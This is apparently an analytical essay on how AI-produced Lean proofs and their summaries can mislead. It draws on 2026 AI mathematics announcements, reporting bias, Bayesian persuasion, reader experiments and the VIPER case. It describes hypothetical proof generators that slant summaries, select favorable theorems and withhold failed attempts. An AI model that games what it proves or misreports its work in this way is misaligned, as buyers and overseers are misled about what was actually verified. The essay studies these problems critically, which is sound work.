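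Readers of AI proofs have a harder task than these participants, who knew that there were only five possible numbers. An AI system could prove an unlimited number of theorems about a scheduler. A buyer who has never thought about bursts of large requests won't notice that the comparison is missing. Even a buyer who does notice faces a stronger form of Dye's problem, because they can't tell whether the generator proved an unfavorable result, tried and failed to prove anything, or never tried.

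Selection is also more powerful when proofs are easy to produce. When a formal proof took a specialist months, a company that showed four theorems had probably not hidden a hundred others. Suppose the new scheduler wins under only 1% of traffic patterns. A generator that checks 1,000 patterns would find about ten wins on average, more than enough for an impressive list.

An honest generator can't remove the doubt by proving in Lean that it left nothing out, because "These are all the comparisons we made" is a claim about what happened, and the kernel has no access to the generator's history. The buyer can detect omissions by choosing the questions itself. If it writes twelve challenge files for comparator and gets four proofs back, it knows which eight are missing, though it still won't know whether the new scheduler loses those comparisons or the proofs were too hard.

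### Choosing what to prove

Even a generator that reports every result can influence readers through its choice of what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses a test and must report its result truthfully. The judge knows how the test works.

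Without any test, the judge would convict nobody, because 30% is below 50%. With a perfect test, the judge would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
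| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

When the test points to guilt, the probability of guilt is 30/(30 + 30), or 50%, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions even though the judge reasons correctly. No test could produce more, because at least half of the people convicted must be guilty and there are only 30 guilty defendants. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most 30/0.9, or about 33 people.

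The judge gains nothing from this test. Acquitting everyone would be right for the 70 innocent defendants. With the test, the judge correctly convicts the 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70 correct decisions.

A generator that chooses which theorem to prove is in a similar position. Suppose 30% of the schedulers it might deliver would serve the company better than the old one, and the company adopts a scheduler only if it thinks the chance of improvement is at least 50%. The generator could choose a theorem that holds for every good scheduler and for 3/7 of the bad ones. The 200-millisecond guarantee for short queues might be such a theorem, since a scheduler can satisfy it and still perform terribly in busy hours. If the generator truthfully reported whether each scheduler satisfied the theorem, the company would adopt 60% of them, and half of those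 would be no better than the old one.

The analogy is loose, and most of the differences leave the company worse off than the judge. The prosecutor commits to one test and reports whatever it finds, but a generator that fails to prove a strong theorem can weaken it until a proof succeeds and mention only the final version. The judge also knows how often the test points to guilt when the defendant is innocent, while the company probably doesn't know how many bad schedulers would satisfy the theorem. If the company accepts any verified guarantee, the generator can choose one that every scheduler satisfies and sell all its schedulers, including the bad ones.

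The company's one advantage is that it can ask for a different theorem. However, a proof search may end without an answer, while the prosecutor's test always gives one. A theorem that the generator fails to prove could still be true.

### "Open" problems that nobody had studied

In AI mathematics, developers mostly leave out failed attempts, not valid theorems. These omissions give no reason to doubt the announced theorems, but they affect what readers infer about the system, such as its chance of solving the next problem and the likely cost. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says most of the public evidence on these points is subject to "severe reporting bias". He adds that developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much computing they used or how much people helped.

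How impressive a solution is also depends on how many people had tried to find one. The Erdős problems show how easily readers can overestimate that number. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, ranging from famous conjectures to passing remarks. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand of them on a website that marks each as open or solved. On the site, "open" has meant that Bloom knew of no solution.

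In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney thought Erdős problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. *OpenAI's 'embarrassing' math* (Ha, 2025) reports that OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced in a since-deleted post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom objected publicly.

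Weil's description of the problems as "previously unsolved" was false. If Weil had written only that GPT-5 found solutions to ten problems listed as open, the sentence would have been true but nearly as misleading, because most readers would have taken "found" to mean "discovered". A Lean proof would not have exposed the error, because Lean's kernel checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the problem was already solved.

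People without a product to sell made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price posted a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning. They believed it was the first solution a language model had found on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and urged others to search the literature more carefully. Ten days later, he and Price had a solution to problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier proof.

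Even a new solution can look harder than it was. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports Tao's warning that when a problem has stayed open for 50 years, it is more likely that nobody seriously tried it than that it resisted 50 years of effort. This doesn't apply to every Erdős problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom agree that AI systems solved many obscure problems with simple variations on known methods, but note that problems 90, 146 and 183 were famous and the subject of many papers. OpenAI's models solved all three, the last two in *Ten Advances*.

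The original announcement of *Ten Advances* said the problems it addressed had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Mathematicians disputed this in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Stephen Miller said the sphere-packing proof relies on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. Francesco Fournier-Facio said the key step in constructing a non-sofic group combines ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. OpenAI then changed the wording. A reader who believed these fields had made no progress for a decade would overestimate how far the model had advanced them, although neither objection shows an error in the proofs.

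### Early counts of failures

On January 17, 2026, Tao (2026) praised a public database, started by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, that records both failed and successful attempts by leading models to solve open problems. He inferred from it that the true success rate on Erdős problems was only one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, he noted, even that rate produces a substantial number of solutions, mostly to the easier problems. Three months later, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he still described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

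The database, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, warns that "solved" there means only that a model claimed a solution. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers of First Proof, told Scientific American that a model will come up with a solution 90% of the time, whether or not the solution is right. Requiring a Lean proof would remove the false claims, but it wouldn't help anyone count the failures unless the developer also recorded the attempts that Lean rejected.

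Google DeepMind published the number of problems attempted and solved in two of its own projects. In January, a team reported running the company's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May, another team reported resolving 9 of 353 problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

Counts like these depend on what the developer treats as one problem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the 353 items were formal statements, some of which were separate parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes covered seven problems. The team unambiguously resolved four of them, whether it resolved a fifth depends on how one interprets "density", and two remain open.

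First Proof left developers less room for selection, because mathematicians chose its ten problems and published the list. OpenAI published all ten of its model's attempts and judged at least five likely to be correct. If it had published only those five, readers could have seen from the list that five were missing. This is close to the situation in which Grossman and Milgrom's argument works.

### Attempts and costs in *Ten Advances*

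Nobody outside OpenAI knew which problems the company had tried for *Ten Advances*. OpenAI calls the results "a selection of ten", but its announcement doesn't say how many problems it attempted. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that "we did try other major problems without success", including Millennium Prize problems, but he gave no number either. theHigherGeometer passed on a rumor from a mathematics blog that the team had tried about 500 problems, for a success rate of about 2%, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

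Reports of the cost also differ. OpenAI put the cost of the "total number of tokens" that the solutions required at roughly $2,000. This most naturally means $2,000 for all ten, an average of $200 each, and Scientific American also called it the total. Willison wrote on the day of the release that OpenAI had spent less than $2,000 on each problem. He may have misread the figure, or he may have seen different wording, since OpenAI revised the announcement over the following days. The revised text supports the $200 average.

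On either reading, the figure covers only problems that the model solved. If the rumor of 500 attempts were right and each failure cost as much as an average success, $200, the search would have cost $100,000, or $10,000 per solution. A mathematician deciding whether to try the model on a new problem needs the cost per solution with failures included. A budget of $200 would be reasonable if every attempt succeeded, but at a 2% success rate it would probably not produce a solution.

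*FrontierMath Erdős* shows how much the two kinds of figure can differ. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies announce "a numerator without a denominator", and designed their benchmark to supply both. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. An attempt succeeded if comparator accepted a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation.

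An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other models resolved none. The same version also disproved problem 1, a 1931 question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. Adamczewski and Bloom left this result out of the score and reported it separately because the attempt cost $405.

The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247. A company that mentioned only those could truthfully say that its model had solved two important problems for $465. The full run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings brought Astra's total to five conjectures. The cheapest successful attempts at those five cost about $1,600 in total, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Some of that money went to solving the same problems again, so comparing the two totals exaggerates the cost of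 finding each solution once. Even so, a company could truthfully give $1,600 as the cost of the tokens the solutions needed, which is close to OpenAI's figure for ten.

OpenAI also didn't report how its earlier models performed on the ten problems, so readers couldn't tell whether Astra was a large advance or whether nobody had tried the older models on these problems. Levent Alpöge supplied part of the comparison by testing Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to thezvi, he had solutions to five of the ten within 24 hours, using a generic prompt and no internet access. The critic Gary Marcus took this as evidence that OpenAI had fooled people.

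The comparison is hard to interpret. OpenAI selected these problems because Astra had solved them, so Astra necessarily scores ten out of ten. An equally capable model with different strengths would probably score lower on the same list. On the other hand, Alpöge knew that an AI system could solve every problem on the list, which OpenAI did not know when it started. A fair test would run both models on every problem OpenAI tried, including the failures.

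### The October release

OpenAI disclosed more two months later. On October 6, after consulting an advisory group of mathematicians, it published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems.

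That is progress, but not always a solution. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release was also selective in its explanations, since OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

| Effort in 2026 | Problems attempted | Reported outcome | Share |
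| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 new solutions and 9 found in the literature | 0.6% new |
| OpenAI on First Proof, February | 10 | At least 5 attempts probably correct | 50% or more |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 formal statements | 9 resolved | 2.5% |
| *Ten Advances*, August | Not disclosed | 10 results | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on *FrontierMath Erdős* | 68 | 2 resolved within budget | 3% |
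| OpenAI, October | About 4,000 | Progress in 372 groups | About 9%, if each group is one problem |

The systems can't be ranked by these percentages, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. Bloom picked hard ones. In May, the DeepMind team used whatever problems other people had already written in Lean. A developer that chooses its own list can raise its success rate by adding easy problems, so the number of attempts is useful only to readers who also know how the problems were chosen. OpenAI's 9% could reflect a much stronger model, an easier list or both.

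## How a checked result lends credibility to unchecked claims

When Lean accepts a proof, readers have good reason to believe the formal statement. Transfer of trust occurs when they extend that confidence to claims nobody checked, such as a recommendation, a history of the problem or an assurance that no human helped.

Some of this confidence is justified. Any claim that follows from the theorem is as well supported as the theorem itself, so a buyer can safely believe that the request scheduler answers within 200 milliseconds when the queue never exceeds 500 requests. The advice to "adopt it immediately" doesn't follow from the theorem, and a passed check can support it only indirectly, by making it more likely that the generator generally gives good advice.

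### What a passed check implies about the generator

Suppose 30% of generators slant their summaries to make a sale and the other 70% are candid. The buyer receives a theorem that Lean has accepted and wants to know how likely it is that the generator is slanted. By Bayes' rule,

P(slanted | pass) = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b),

where a is the share of slanted generators whose proofs pass and b is the share of candid ones. If a and b are equal, they cancel and the probability stays at 30%. That is a natural starting point, since a generator that wants to mislead buyers can be just as good at proving theorems as one that doesn't.

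| Slanted generators that pass | Candid generators that pass | Chance of slant after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 75% | 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.525) = 30% |
| 90% | 60% | 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42) = 39% |
| 60% | 90% | 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.63) = 22% |

In the second row, a passed check is weak evidence that the generator is slanted. This could happen if slanted generators choose theorems that are easy to prove, while candid ones attempt the theorem the buyer needs, such as a bound for busy hours, and often fail. The third row could apply if candid generators test their programs more carefully before attempting a proof.

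Only the ratio of a to b matters, so a harder theorem doesn't help by itself. If just 1% of each group could prove it, the chance of slant would still be 30%. A long record of accepted proofs doesn't help either if both groups would have built up the same record.

### The argument from competence

This calculation leaves out honest mistakes, which also make summaries wrong. Passing a hard check is evidence of skill, and a skilled generator that tries to describe its work honestly should make fewer mistakes.

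Suppose that half of all honest generators are skilled. Skilled ones pass the check 80% of the time and write an accurate summary 90% of the time, while unskilled ones do so 20% and 50% of the time. Before the check, the chance of an accurate summary is 70%. After a pass, the chance that the generator is skilled rises to 80%, so the chance of an accurate summary rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%. A buyer who knew the generator was honest would be right to trust the summary more after a pass.

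The argument works only if models that are good at proving are also good at describing, and the evidence on this is mixed. The models that solved hard problems in 2026 also translate textbook statements into Lean more faithfully than their predecessors did. But they seem to be worse at judging what a reader needs to know. thezvi reports that Elliot Glazer, who works on AI and mathematics, thinks the greatest weakness of Astra and of OpenAI's earlier model Sol is that they can't tell which steps are hard when they explain a proof.

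Yuen, whose theorem on quantum games Astra extended, presumed that the proof was correct, partly because OpenAI had supplied a Lean version, but the manuscript disappointed him. A paper that buries its key idea normally makes him "immediately suspicious" that the writers are hiding something. The Lean proof eased that suspicion about correctness but did not improve his opinion of the explanation. Most readers know much less than Yuen about what a proof should look like, so they might not separate a proof's correctness from the quality of its explanation as clearly as he did.

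Skill at proving theorems also helps little with many of the claims in the accompanying text. Whether a company should adopt the scheduler depends on its traffic and on how much harm late answers would do, and whether a result is new depends on the existing literature.

### Experiments on readers

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether technical material impresses people who can't evaluate it. He recruited 200 Americans with a postgraduate degree and showed each of them two published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and one about the job prospects of people with a criminal record. He picked one abstract at random and added a sentence from an unrelated paper, containing an equation that made no sense there. Participants then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

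| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |
| All | 200 | +4.7 points |

The overall gain is about a fifth of a standard deviation. People who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read 10 to 100, so general research experience did not seem to protect them. Mathematical training may have, although Eriksson notes that the groups could differ in other ways.

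Eriksson's article reports only one experiment, and the group with the largest gain was small. A similar effect has better support. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) found that people without training in neuroscience were more satisfied with explanations of behavior when the explanations included irrelevant facts about the brain, and Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found the same in new experiments.

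Unlike a nonsense equation, a Lean proof is real evidence for something. In that respect it is more like a citation, which readers can check but often don't. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. Some of those who saw citations got random ones taken from other people's questions.

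Answers with valid citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers without any, and five citations were no better than one. Participants checked the citations, by hovering over them to see the web address, for only about 10% of the answers that had any.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their data support this only weakly. Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than answers with valid ones, and only about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. The gain disappeared when participants checked a random citation. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats each participant's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The evidence that valid citations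 raise trust is more convincing. It suggests that offering evidence raises trust among people who never look at it, and a link to a Lean file might have the same effect.

Unlike those two experiments, *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) examined how a label on one claim affects belief in the claims around it, using news headlines. In the first study, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For roughly half of the participants, six of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warning lowered the average accuracy rating of those headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average rating of false headlines without a warning rose from 0.220 to 0.229, apparently because some people took the missing warning to mean that fact-checkers had approved them. When asked, 21.5% of participants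 said they had thought so.

This inference can be rational. Suppose half of all headlines are true, and fact-checkers examine half of them and put a warning on every false one they find. Of 100 headlines, the 50 true ones and the 25 unexamined false ones carry no warning, so a headline without a warning has a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%.

The effect was tiny in the first study but larger in a second, which asked 1,568 people whether they would share each headline. The warning was the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Participants said they would share 36.2% of the unstamped false headlines, compared with 29.8% in a control group that saw no stamps. Other evidence is less consistent. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton et al., 2019) found no reliable effect of such warnings on headlines that didn't carry them.

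A third group in the second study is more relevant to Lean, because a Lean proof is a mark of approval, not a warning. This group saw "FALSE" stamps on most of the false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on most of the true ones, and was slightly less willing than the control group to share unstamped headlines. Once people had seen headlines marked as true, they no longer took a missing stamp as a sign of approval.

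This result is evidence against the simplest fear about transfer of trust, that marking one claim as verified makes readers trust the unmarked claims near it. Readers who see that a page marks its theorem as verified but not its recommendation may trust the recommendation less than if the page had no marks. Trust is more likely to transfer when one mark appears to cover the whole page, as a "formally verified" banner would.

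OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the collection's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. The guide in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) puts a "Lean" badge on each family of papers that has a formalization, and repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without a formalization "could have issues". The labeling is clear, but the badge applies to a whole family. Many families contain several papers, and a reader who opens one of them can't tell from the badge whether Lean checked that paper's theorem.

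The lack of a Lean proof is also informative. Suppose 90 of 100 manuscripts are correct, and the model can produce a Lean proof for half of the correct ones and none of the incorrect ones. Ten of the 55 manuscripts without a proof would then be wrong, or 18%, compared with 10% of the whole collection. Readers who trust these 55 more because the other 45 were formalized would be adjusting their confidence in the wrong direction.

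None of these three experiments used the label "formally verified". A direct test could show readers the same recommendation beside a theorem with no label, a theorem with a label covering only the theorem, or a theorem with a label that seems to cover everything. Eriksson's and Ding's results suggest that the broad label would increase trust in the recommendation, while Pennycook's suggest that the theorem-only label might reduce it.

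### The VIPER microprocessor

People were overstating what formal proofs showed long before language models could write them. In the 1980s, researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems in which a fault could kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. They kept the design simple to make formal verification possible.

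The designers described VIPER at four levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do. The second modeled the main steps the processor goes through, the third was a "block model" of its registers, arithmetic unit and other parts, and the fourth was the circuit of logic gates. A proof that the gates carry out the instructions correctly would have to connect all four levels.

Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge worked on the proofs with HOL, a proof assistant that follows the same basic design as Lean. She proved that the model of the main steps agrees with the top-level specification, but finished only part of the proof for the block model. The designers relied on simulation and testing to compare the block model with the gates. Promotional material nonetheless described VIPER as the first commercial microprocessor with both a formal specification and a proof that the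 chip conformed to it.

Cohn (1989) objected to such language in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, partly because the proofs stopped well above the level of the gates. She also argued more generally that no proof can establish that a chip does what its designers intended. A proof relates one formal description to another, but a chip is a physical object and the intention is an idea in the designers' heads. Finishing the proofs would have answered her first objection, but a manufacturer could answer the second only by changing the claim.

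Brock and Hunt (1991), who reviewed the work for NASA, confirmed that researchers had proved some levels consistent with each other but had never completed the formal verification. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology, had already sued the Ministry of Defence that year, alleging that the claims about proof had misrepresented the product. The ministry contested the suit. The sociologist MacKenzie (1991) recounts in *The Fangs of the VIPER* that Charter went into liquidation before a court could hear the case, so no judge ruled on what a seller may call a proof.

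The evidence that the marketing went beyond the proofs is strong, because it comes from the person who wrote the proofs and from independent reviewers. The evidence that the marketing misled Charter is much weaker, because Charter was seeking damages and no court tested its account. Cohn's completed theorem was not in dispute, but as with the scheduler, a buyer could have accepted it and still been wrong about the product.

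### Novelty and credit in *Ten Advances*

OpenAI claimed in its announcement that the problems in *Ten Advances* had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade." This claim is disputed, and Lean had not checked it.

One of the ten results showed that non-sofic groups exist. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate every finite piece of its multiplication table as closely as desired. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of a group without this property. The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics (2026), where the mathematician Gábor Kun works, explains how the proof builds on two earlier results.

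In 2016, Kun showed that finite graphs approximating a group with Kazhdan's property (T) can be split into highly connected pieces, called expanders, after a negligible change. In 2019, he and Andreas Thom showed that a good approximation on a single expander severely restricts any group that commutes with the action of the property-(T) group. Astra found a way to match the separate pieces from Kun's theorem and extract one expander, so that the Kun–Thom theorem applies. It then chose a copy of Thompson's group V as the commuting group, which violates the restriction. This contradiction shows that the whole group can't be sofic.

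According to the institute, OpenAI's manuscript names both earlier theorems as the principal inputs to this part of the proof. Its readers would therefore have learned about recent progress, while most readers of the announcement would have thought the field was at a standstill. OpenAI could have defended the announcement as literally true, since "the main result" was a non-sofic group and nobody had constructed one. Instead, it changed the wording, and Scientific American described the update as more accurate.

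The complaint about sphere packing was more serious because it concerned the manuscript too. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's paper presented the argument from Stephen Miller's 2016 paper as its own. Miller accused OpenAI of deliberately "running roughshod over the work of others" and said the pattern "points to research misconduct". Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper. He blamed a "big PR machine" that "does not care about being 100 percent accurate".

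An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", and added that the company was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI also planned "small updates" to the paper. Miller and Fournier-Facio had objected to how OpenAI described and credited the work, not to its correctness, so taking responsibility for correctness didn't address their complaint. The claim about standards did address it, but the spokesperson simply asserted what the critics denied.

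Miller's charge of deliberate misconduct goes beyond the public evidence. Under US federal rules, using another person's ideas without credit counts as research misconduct only if it is intentional, knowing or reckless. A model can reproduce an argument from its training data without a citation, and the people preparing the manuscript may not recognize the source. OpenAI's change of wording suggests that it came to see the original sentence as inaccurate, not that it knew this on August 1.

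In May, after OpenAI released a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a mathematician named Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*) that she and others had recognized "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited". She said that AI tends to present every idea as its own, and that a human who did the same while knowing of the earlier results would be guilty of "professional malpractice". Her warning gave OpenAI good reason to have specialists review the history of each problem before making claims about it.

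Critics can also understate what was new. Scientific American described the non-sofic proof as pasting together existing ideas through patience rather than a profound leap. But Kun's institute, which had reason to emphasize his contribution, credits Astra with a new method for matching the expanders. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

Nobody in this dispute needed to doubt the theorems. Specialists quickly began working on non-sofic groups. The references in the online encyclopedia MathWorld include August papers by Fournier-Facio and by Kun and Thom that present further examples. Lean's acceptance of the proofs may have encouraged this work, but it could not show which ideas were new. It is unknown whether the Lean proofs made the historical claim more believable to outsiders. The specialists who objected knew the earlier papers, unlike most readers of the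 announcement.

### Claims of autonomy

Companies also claim that people contributed little. In the *Ten Advances* announcement, OpenAI credits its system with the mathematical arguments and says that claiming human authorship of a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would be a misrepresentation. That is right, but overstating the system's independence would also mislead readers.

"Autonomous" can cover several separate claims. People chose the problem and wrote the prompt, possibly with a hint, and they may have run the model many times and kept the best attempt. Lean's kernel checks only the finished proof, so its result is the same whether a model found the proof in one run or a team of mathematicians guided every step.

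In its introduction to the narrations for *Ten Advances*, OpenAI acknowledges that the model "reconstructs how the proof came together". Because a reconstruction is not a record, a narration that mentions no human intervention is weak evidence that none occurred.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI said a single agent with a single prompt had produced almost all of the 372 results. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders can't check the other prompts for hints. They also point out that, as OpenAI disclosed, the standard procedure did not produce a result on the zeros of the zeta function, which is among the most important in the release. "Almost all" therefore leaves out at least one of the results that readers would care about most. Leech and colleagues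 guess that this result took far more computing than the average of about three hours.

Anthropic made a similar claim later that month about an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses each have three terms. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026) that OpenAI's AI had refuted the hypothesis in work released on October 26. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

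A proof can establish that the algorithm is correct and how fast it runs, but not the date, ten days before OpenAI's release, or the absence of human input. Readers who accept those two claims are relying on Anthropic's word. The claim about human input also covers only the core algorithm, so people may have contributed to the rest.

Outsiders can make such claims more plausible by repeating the work. Levent Alpöge did this for five of the *Ten Advances* problems, in runs of Claude Fable that he called "totally autonomous". thezvi also quotes a report that both Fable and OpenAI's Sol had proved that non-sofic groups exist, in their ordinary chat interfaces. If models can do this from a generic prompt, there is less reason to suspect that mathematicians secretly guided Astra. But these reruns don't show what happened in OpenAI's original runs.

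Even a run without human input can depend on human work through the model's training data. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months talking to ChatGPT about the matching of expanders, the step that Astra then completed. Thom asked OpenAI whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Thom says that Mark Sellke of OpenAI answered in one line that this had not happened. Thom argues that the reply addressed only direct access, and he now calls it dishonest.

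Thom's evidence is circumstantial, and he doesn't claim to have proof. He did not switch off training on his conversations until June 29, and he was surprised that Astra took his route when most researchers favored methods from quantum games. A model could have found that route in the published papers by Kun and Thom, which Astra's manuscript cites. Still, Thom's request that OpenAI disclose the basis for its denial was reasonable, and as of September 10 the company had not publicly responded to his posts.

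The same issue arose with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reported that the company denied any ties to other research. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work of two mathematicians in the dispute before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data. But the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. That admission makes the denial more credible, but it also shows how much a short statement such as "that did not happen" can leave out.

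These answers affect whether researchers discuss unpublished ideas with a company's model. A mathematician making that decision may care more about how the company handles those conversations than about any theorem it has proved. Whether sharing an idea is safe "currently depends on believing the lab", as TNW put it.

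## Removing, replacing or checking the accompanying text

Instead of taking the generator's word for everything that Lean leaves unchecked, readers can do without its text, get an explanation from someone else, compare the text with the code, or hear from an opponent. The table gives a rough judgment of which problems each measure could reduce if done well.

| Measure | Mismatch | Framing | Paltering | Selection | Transfer of trust |
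| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the generator to be truthful | Partly | No | Little | No | No |
| Accept only the checked core | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Write the formal statement first | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Let someone else write the summary | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Compare each claim with the code | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Let an opponent reply | Partly | Partly | Yes, if informed | Yes, if informed | Partly |

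Telling the generator to be truthful takes almost no effort, and in experiments by Costello and colleagues it more than halved a model's ability to promote conspiracy theories. But GPT-4o-mini kept nearly nine-tenths of its greenwashing gain under a narrow accuracy rule, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that models overgeneralized more when the prompt asked them to avoid inaccuracies. A generator can also follow the instruction fully and still mislead readers with true statements.

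### Accepting only the checked core

A buyer can accept only the program, the formal statement and the proof. The generator then can't use a summary to slant the account or mislead with true statements. Lean's public leaderboard for formal proofs already works this way. A solution only has to be correct and pass comparator, and the organizers don't try to measure whether people can read it.

Some text remains in the code, in theorem names and any comments. A theorem called `scheduler_always_fast` could mislead a buyer as easily as a summary could, so a careful buyer would replace such names with neutral ones before reading. The generator can still deliver four favorable theorems and withhold the other eight.

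A much larger example came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page announcement and the Lean code but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

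Klowden and Tao write that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", an early impression of whether it explains why the result is true. They warn that a model trained only to produce formally correct proofs could write "odorless" ones, which pass verification but give little insight into the field. They cite AlphaProof's solutions to the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which were correct but contained redundant or inexplicable steps. Mathematicians would find such proofs harder to adapt to other problems.

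The company buying the scheduler doesn't need to understand the proof, but without the accompanying text it would have to measure its own traffic and run its own trial.

Even if an author doesn't write about a result, other people will. On the day Alpöge released his code, Quanta Magazine and Scientific American published articles about it. Most readers will have learned about the proof from unchecked text anyway.

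Removing the formal proof and keeping the text would be worse. Torres reports that on the same day the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no Lean proof, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it.

### Writing the theorem before the proof

A buyer can also write the formal statement before anyone proves it. Suppose the company's queue has never exceeded 3,000 requests, and the company writes a challenge file for comparator that requires an answer within 200 milliseconds for queues of up to 3,000. If the generator's only proof covers queues of up to 1,000 and it submits that, comparator rejects the proof because the statements differ. The company then learns about the limit that the phrase "in any verified condition" would have hidden.

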